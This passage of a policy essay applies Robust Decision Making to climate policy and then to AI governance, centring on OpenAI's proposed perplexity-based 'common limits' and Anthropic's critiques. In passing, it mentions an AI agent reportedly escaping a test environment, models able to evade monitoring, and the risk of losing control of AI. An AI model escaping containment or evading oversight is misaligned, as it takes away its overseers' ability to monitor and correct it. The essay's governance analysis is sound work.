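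In the 2015 talk, whose title is almost the same as the 2002 paper's, Lempert and colleagues call the river model "complicated (but not complex)". It has many parts, but water runs downhill, the reservoirs follow written rules, and the model simulates only one manager, who has no others to imitate or compete with. The difficulty is in not knowing how much rain will fall or how much water people will want.

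The 2002 paper proposed the method for systems whose behavior emerges from the interactions of their parts. Deep uncertainty turned out to be common in much simpler systems, and most of the method's users worked on those. The method therefore became more widely useful than the paper suggested, but there is much less practical experience to support the claim about complex systems.

In *The Effect of Near-Term Policy Choices on Long-Term Greenhouse Gas Transformation Pathways*, Isley, Lempert and colleagues (2015) returned to agent-based modeling to study why some reforms last for decades while others fade. They suspected that lasting reforms create groups with a reason to defend them, as Social Security did with retirees. In their model, firms invest in technology and form coalitions to lobby the government over the carbon price. That price affects which firms prosper, and those firms then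 lobby over the next price.

They compared nine designs for a carbon price in 6,000 futures. Because chance affects each run, they repeated every pairing 50 times:

$$9 \times 6{,}000 \times 50 = 2{,}700{,}000$$

Returning the revenue to firms in proportion to their market share made emissions fall faster in the long run, because it gave firms a stake in keeping the policy. In some futures, the difference was about one percentage point in the rate of decarbonization, sustained for decades. Over 40 years, a quantity that shrinks by 3 percent a year instead of 2 ends up about a third smaller. Excluding established firms from the carbon price made little difference.

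The 2002 paper had promised this kind of result, and a model with fixed political support for the tax could not have produced it. But Isley and colleagues were offering a framework to other researchers, while the Colorado analysts were working for the people who run the river. Using agents also made the exercise 50 times as large as it would have been with a model that gives the same answer every time. The result depends on a theory of lobbying, which is much harder to check than a model of a reservoir. In the talk, Lempert and colleagues add that it may also matter which agency administers the price, but that studying this takes the lobbying model beyond its intended range.

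### "Robust" has no single meaning

The definition of a robust strategy does not specify what counts as performing "well" or how "wide" the range of futures must be, and how these terms are interpreted can determine which strategy ranks first. The payoffs below are invented.

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
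| A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 95 | 20 | 42 | 76.25 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 73.75 |
| C | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 38 | 62 |

Someone who wants the best worst case chooses C, someone who follows Savage's regret rule chooses B, and someone who weights the futures equally chooses A. RDM analysts often count the futures in which a strategy does well enough, but the result then depends on the threshold. If "well enough" means a regret below 25, B passes in all four futures and A passes in three. If it means having the highest payoff, A passes in three and B passes in none.

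Another problem with regret is that adding a strategy can change how the existing ones rank. Hardly anyone would choose a strategy D that pays 120 in Future 2 and 10 in each of the others, but adding it raises the best payoff in Future 2, against which regret is measured. B's largest regret becomes 45 while A's stays at 42, so Savage's rule now ranks A above B, although their payoffs haven't changed.

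Lempert replies, with some justification, that no criterion is best in all circumstances and that choosing one is part of framing the problem. A hospital planning its emergency power supply should care more about the worst case than an investor with a hundred small projects, and no theorem requires them to use the same rule. RDM analysts also tend to show people the tradeoffs instead of naming a single best option. In this example, the useful finding is that the choice between A and B depends entirely on Future 3.

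Still, Lempert's complaint about probabilities also applies to this reply, because people can pick whichever criterion favors the policy they already want. Agreeing on the criterion before seeing the results would help, but RDM encourages people to reframe the problem after seeing them.

### Hidden weights

A Bayesian would say that the table contains probabilities even if nobody wrote them down. Suppose Future 3 is a drought, and an analyst splits it into one with a warm spring and one with a cold spring, with the same payoffs in both. There are now five futures. With equal weights, A's average falls to 65 and B's to 71, so B ranks higher. The split raised the weight on drought from 25 to 40 percent, although the analyst learned nothing about the world.

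This trick doesn't affect the worst-case and regret rules, because duplicates don't change an extreme. But those rules are very sensitive to whether a future is included at all. Without Future 3, A is best by every rule. Deciding that a future is plausible enough to include is a judgment about probability, and under the worst-case rule a single such judgment can determine which option is chosen. Similarly, the water agency's 120 failures in 200 futures amount to a 60 percent chance of failure only if the 200 futures are equally likely.

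RDM can answer by using a set of probability distributions. Let $q$ be the probability of Future 3, with the others equally likely. The expected values of A and B are

$$E_A = 95 - 75q, \qquad E_B = 78.3 - 18.3q$$

B is better than A when $q$ is above about 0.29, and C is better than B only above about 0.89. If the parties' estimates of $q$ range from 0.2 to 0.6, B is at most about 5 points behind the best strategy, while A can be 17 points behind.

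The parties still have to agree on the range and how to use it. Athanasoglou, Bosetti and Drouet (2021), in *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, rate a carbon budget by the share of plausible distributions under which it meets a goal with a chosen probability. They acknowledge that this gives every distribution equal weight, which amounts to a uniform prior over the distributions, so the method still relies on Bayesian weights. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that RDM avoids judgments of probability. The more modest defense is that agreeing on a range is easier than agreeing on a number, and that people can see how much the result depends on the range.

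### When every model may be wrong

Economists have recently attacked the same problem with formal decision theory. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, separate doubt about which model is right from the fear that none of them is. They combined five models of the economy and energy system with two accounts of climate damage to get ten models in all, and used these to compare limits on total carbon dioxide emissions. In slightly simplified notation, they score a policy $a$ by

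$$V(a) = \min_p \left\{ \sum_s u(a,s)\,p(s) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \min_\theta R(p \,\|\, q_\theta) \right\}$$

Here $u(a,s)$ is the policy's value in state of the world $s$, $q_\theta$ is the probability distribution that model $\theta$ gives, and $p$ is any probability distribution. An imagined opponent chooses $p$ to make the policy look as bad as possible but incurs a penalty, $R$, for straying from the nearest model. A larger $\lambda$ reflects more fear that the models are wrong and makes the penalty smaller. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the opponent can only pick the worst of the ten models.

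The results show that different kinds of caution lead to different emission limits. Judging each policy by the model in which it performed worst led to laxer limits than averaging the models, because one model projected very high costs for cutting emissions. Guarding against the possibility that all the models were wrong led to stricter limits than the worst-model rule, because uncertainty about climate damage grows quickly as the planet warms. A government that wants to be careful has to say whether it is more worried about expensive cuts or about damage that nobody has modeled.

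This approach ranks the policies, and its formula includes every assumption behind the ranking. But Ghirri and colleagues have no firm basis for choosing $\lambda$, so they try a wide range of values and see how the answer changes, much as an exploratory modeler would. The penalty also becomes infinite for any outcome to which all ten models give zero probability, so the opponent can't use it. The experts who invented surprises for the 2003 book could add such outcomes to the simulation, but they might not think of the right ones.

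### Does it lead to better decisions?

Most of the evidence for RDM comes from the people who developed it. The water agency's drop from 120 failures to 25 occurred in a model, and the agency will see only one future for the real river and aquifers. That single outcome would prove little, because luck also affects how decisions turn out.

Laboratory tests avoid this difficulty by giving many people the same problem. Budescu, Lempert and colleagues (2013) studied how people chose with and without a decision aid when probabilities were imprecise. Gong and colleagues (2017), including Lempert, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, giving some a set of scenarios and others forecasts. Participants in both conditions explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently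 because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

That is good evidence that the presentation changes what people choose, but weaker evidence that they choose better, because the test assumes that a robust choice is a good one, which is the point in dispute. Lempert has acknowledged that the method needs much more evaluation. He also notes that building a suitable model costs more than many organizations can afford.

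RAND now describes RDM as a general framework that researchers worldwide are developing, and an alliance of ten large American water utilities recommends this family of methods for long-term planning. Ordinary planners seem to use them much less. In *Lost in Projection*, Curran, Hardaway and Logan (2026) reviewed 39 climate risk assessments that 37 cities had submitted to an international database. Only 54 percent of the documents treated sea-level rise as deeply uncertain. Of 24 decisions or recommendations that used estimates of sea-level rise, 17 relied on a single projection and two used ideas from the study of deep uncertainty.

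Neither Gibraltar's assessment nor the plan for O'ahu, Hawaii, was a full RDM analysis. Gibraltar's assessment recommended planning around the territory's vulnerabilities instead of one expected future, and O'ahu's plan used a related method that sequences actions and switches between them as conditions change. The reviewers also listed both documents as using a single projection elsewhere. The guidance for southeast Florida gave planners a range up to 2070 and a single curve after that, although the later period is less certain.

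Curran and colleagues suggest that many planners don't recognize deep uncertainty, and that those who do often lack the skills and data to use the methods. Their sample covers only public documents in English from 2018 to 2022 about one hazard. Cities may do more sophisticated work that they don't publish. But cities that report to such a database are probably more engaged with climate change than most, so the true rate of use could be even lower.

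## What the argument offers for governing AI

The 2002 paper demonstrates its method on climate policy, and Lempert seems to have said little about AI policy since. In an April 2025 RAND paper, he argues that some transformation of society is inevitable and will surprise both experts and decision-makers. *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025) lists "disruptive new technologies" among the results of seven decades of growth, but its subject is the public conversation about climate change. His talk *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (2021) mentions machine learning only as a possible tool for analyzing model runs.

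Lempert's general advice about complex systems bears on AI. In *Learning from DMDU and Complexity*, a post for a 2020 meeting on deep uncertainty, he writes that people in charge of a complicated system try to predict and control it, but with a complex system they have to probe it to learn its state and then respond.

Others at RAND have written about AI directly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, instead of trying to win or slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements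 of national AI strategy.

Both proposals favor robust strategies, as Lempert does, but the hard part of his method is testing them. Rich Girven describes crisis simulations in which officials test their assumptions and look for interventions that "hold up under uncertainty". A simulation like this can cover only a few futures, but its human players may do things no modeler would have thought to program.

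### Methods in search of a model

In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) considers how public agencies should decide whether and how to use AI. Under great uncertainty, a decision-maker lacks probabilities and may also lack a full list of outcomes or options, or not know where the problem begins and ends. Nordström argues that AI policy fits this description. People don't agree on what counts as AI, so the scope of any rule is unclear. An algorithm can pick up a pattern that nobody meant to guide its decisions. Private companies develop the technology so quickly that a regulation may be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

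An ensemble can deal with part of this. An analyst who doesn't know how fast AI will improve can try many speeds, but can't include an outcome nobody has imagined, because an ensemble contains only futures its model can produce. Nordström focuses instead on how officials frame and time a decision, including whether they have to settle everything at once. In 2025 Noam Kolt and colleagues drew on the science of complex systems to argue that AI governance needs early intervention, adaptable institutions, and risk thresholds that trigger a response in time.

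Some writers have proposed using the full set of methods. *Rebooting AI Governance* recommends methods for deep uncertainty partly because AI governance deals with a system of both people and technology. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that perform well in almost all of them. Nobody seems to have published a study yet that compares policies across a large ensemble of AI futures.

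The uncertainties in such a study would include the speed of progress, how long people can still monitor what models do, and how many companies obey a rule. The policies might be capability limits, inspections or liability laws. These inputs would be easy to list, but the relationships between them would be difficult to model. The Colorado River analysts had an established model of the reservoirs, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, governments and the AI systems themselves affect one another.

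### Does the forecasting record favor dropping forecasts?

AI is a good test of the case against relying on predictions because many people made numerical forecasts about it, and some can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. He expected faster progress than most. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he estimated that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

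Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved math problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

A policy timed to the typical forecast would have come years late, which is the kind of failure that worried Lempert. Averaging the forecasts wouldn't have helped much, since most erred in the same direction.

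But some people did much better than others. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd traced his own early misses to two mistakes. He had forecast a pace between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and he had misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

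Over short periods, forecasters have done reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

The record is therefore a reason to improve forecasts, but it is less useful for deciding whom to believe about the next five years. Someone choosing advisers in early 2025 would have had good reason to trust the superforecasters' track record and to discount company leaders, who have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress.

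The same errors could also spoil an ensemble. Analysts have to set the range for the speed of progress, and they would probably ask the same experts. In 2025, a range that stopped at 60 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 would have looked wide, but it would have excluded what happened. A search for counterexamples would have missed that outcome because it covers only futures within the range.

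Forecasts are probably most useful when people first ask what the decision depends on, as the subsidy study did. Suppose a government can open an AI inspection office now or wait three years. With invented figures, opening it too early wastes 1 unit of money, and not having it when it is needed costs 4. By that study's calculation, the government should open the office now if the probability of needing it within three years is above 20 percent. If one forecaster says 30 percent and another says 70, the government should open it despite their disagreement. If the first says 10 percent instead, the disagreement affects the decision, and better forecasts are worth paying for.

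### A capability limit that changes over time

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a rule that resembles an adaptive strategy. The comparison with Lempert's work is an outside one, not the company's own. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a text has $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes at position $i$, the model's loss and perplexity are

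$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

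In Lempert's terms, perplexity is the signpost, stopping is the planned change, and the monitoring milestone is the condition for continuing. The subsidy in his climate example had a similar rule, based on market share. He and Robalino could simulate that rule because it included numbers, which OpenAI's rule doesn't yet have.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic, a rival company where he is chief science officer. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), lists them. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for doing tasks well. It is also easy to manipulate, because a company can change its training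 so that the loss looks worse although the model is no weaker. Finally, a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Kaplan supports the first objection with scores that combine many tests of ability. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but very different scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3 in the same way and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. The table shows two invented limits for these models: a loss limit that only GPT-4.5 crosses, and a score limit of 140.

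| Model | Capability score | Loss limit | Score limit | Both limits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Stops | Allows | Stops |
| o1 | 142.5 | Allows | Stops | Stops |
| o3 | 149 | Allows | Stops | Stops |

The loss limit stops the wrong model if the aim is to restrain the most capable ones. Using both limits stops o1 and o3, but also stops GPT-4.5. Kaplan acknowledges that loss still has one advantage, which is that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, before they test the finished model. He would therefore keep loss and add measures of overall capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research.

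Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe another way the measure could go wrong in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and the model would look weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways to slow AI development. They also think it would be harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it uses a concrete number.

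In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, as long as both companies used the same text.

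This exchange is much like the search for counterexamples in exploratory modeling. Pachocki proposed a rule, his critics described circumstances in which it would fail, and Kaplan suggested a revision. Researchers could then use a simulation to test the revised rule under thousands of assumptions about how companies behave.

### Where AI is the harder case

Robalino and Lempert could reject futures that didn't fit the energy market of 1995. AI has a much shorter history, and there is hardly any evidence about how governments and companies behave under strict capability limits. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic help a little, since a simulation of AI progress ought to reproduce them, but an analyst can still rule out few futures. In a large enough ensemble, every policy may therefore fail somewhere. The best defense of the method is that forecasting depends even more on the missing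 history. If no policy is robust, a government can still use the analysis to see what it is betting on when it chooses one.

Another difficulty is that AI companies, unlike a river, will respond to the rules for managing them. They may manipulate the measure, move their effort to whatever the rule leaves out, or refuse to sign. A cautious company can also lose its lead. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Agent-based models are well suited to this problem. Isley and colleagues used one to simulate firms lobbying over a carbon price, and a similar model could let simulated AI companies try each of the tricks that Kaplan and the other critics describe, though its results would be as hard to check as those of the lobbying study.

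Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Lempert's advice to probe and respond works if a failed probe does limited damage. A government can end a subsidy that doesn't work, but it may be unable to regain control of an AI system. Savage's regret rule is a poor guide here because it ignores how likely each future is. If one future contains a catastrophe far worse than any other loss, an analyst following the rule will choose whatever policy avoids it. If delay could also end in catastrophe, because a less careful rival gets ahead, the choice depends on which disaster the analyst rated as worse.

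The best reply is to place the signpost well before the harm and ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify stopping there. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This preference ranks the outcomes, but setting a limit also requires deciding how much risk of losing control is acceptable.

AI also changes faster than most institutions review their plans. The California water agency checks its supplies every five years, but FrontierMath scores went from 40 to 94 percent in about nine months. An institution with annual reviews that saw models fail most of the problems in December 2025 would not have checked again until after models could solve nearly all of them. Nordström discusses "soft law", such as codes of conduct, which organizations can revise faster than legislation but can't directly enforce. OpenAI's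 common limits would also lack direct enforcement unless governments adopted them.

A rule can cope better with speed if a measurement triggers it instead of a date, as Pachocki proposes, and if the trigger allows for delay. Suppose a measure rises by $g$ points a month and a government needs $d$ months to act. To act by the time the measure reaches $T$, it has to start at

$$T - g\,d$$

FrontierMath scores rose by an average of 6 points a month over those nine months. A government that needed three months to prepare and wanted to act by the time scores reached 80 percent would have had to start preparing at 62 percent. But it would have needed to know $g$ in advance, and an estimate based on slower progress would have set the trigger too high. An adaptive rule for AI therefore still requires forecasts, though only for the next few months.
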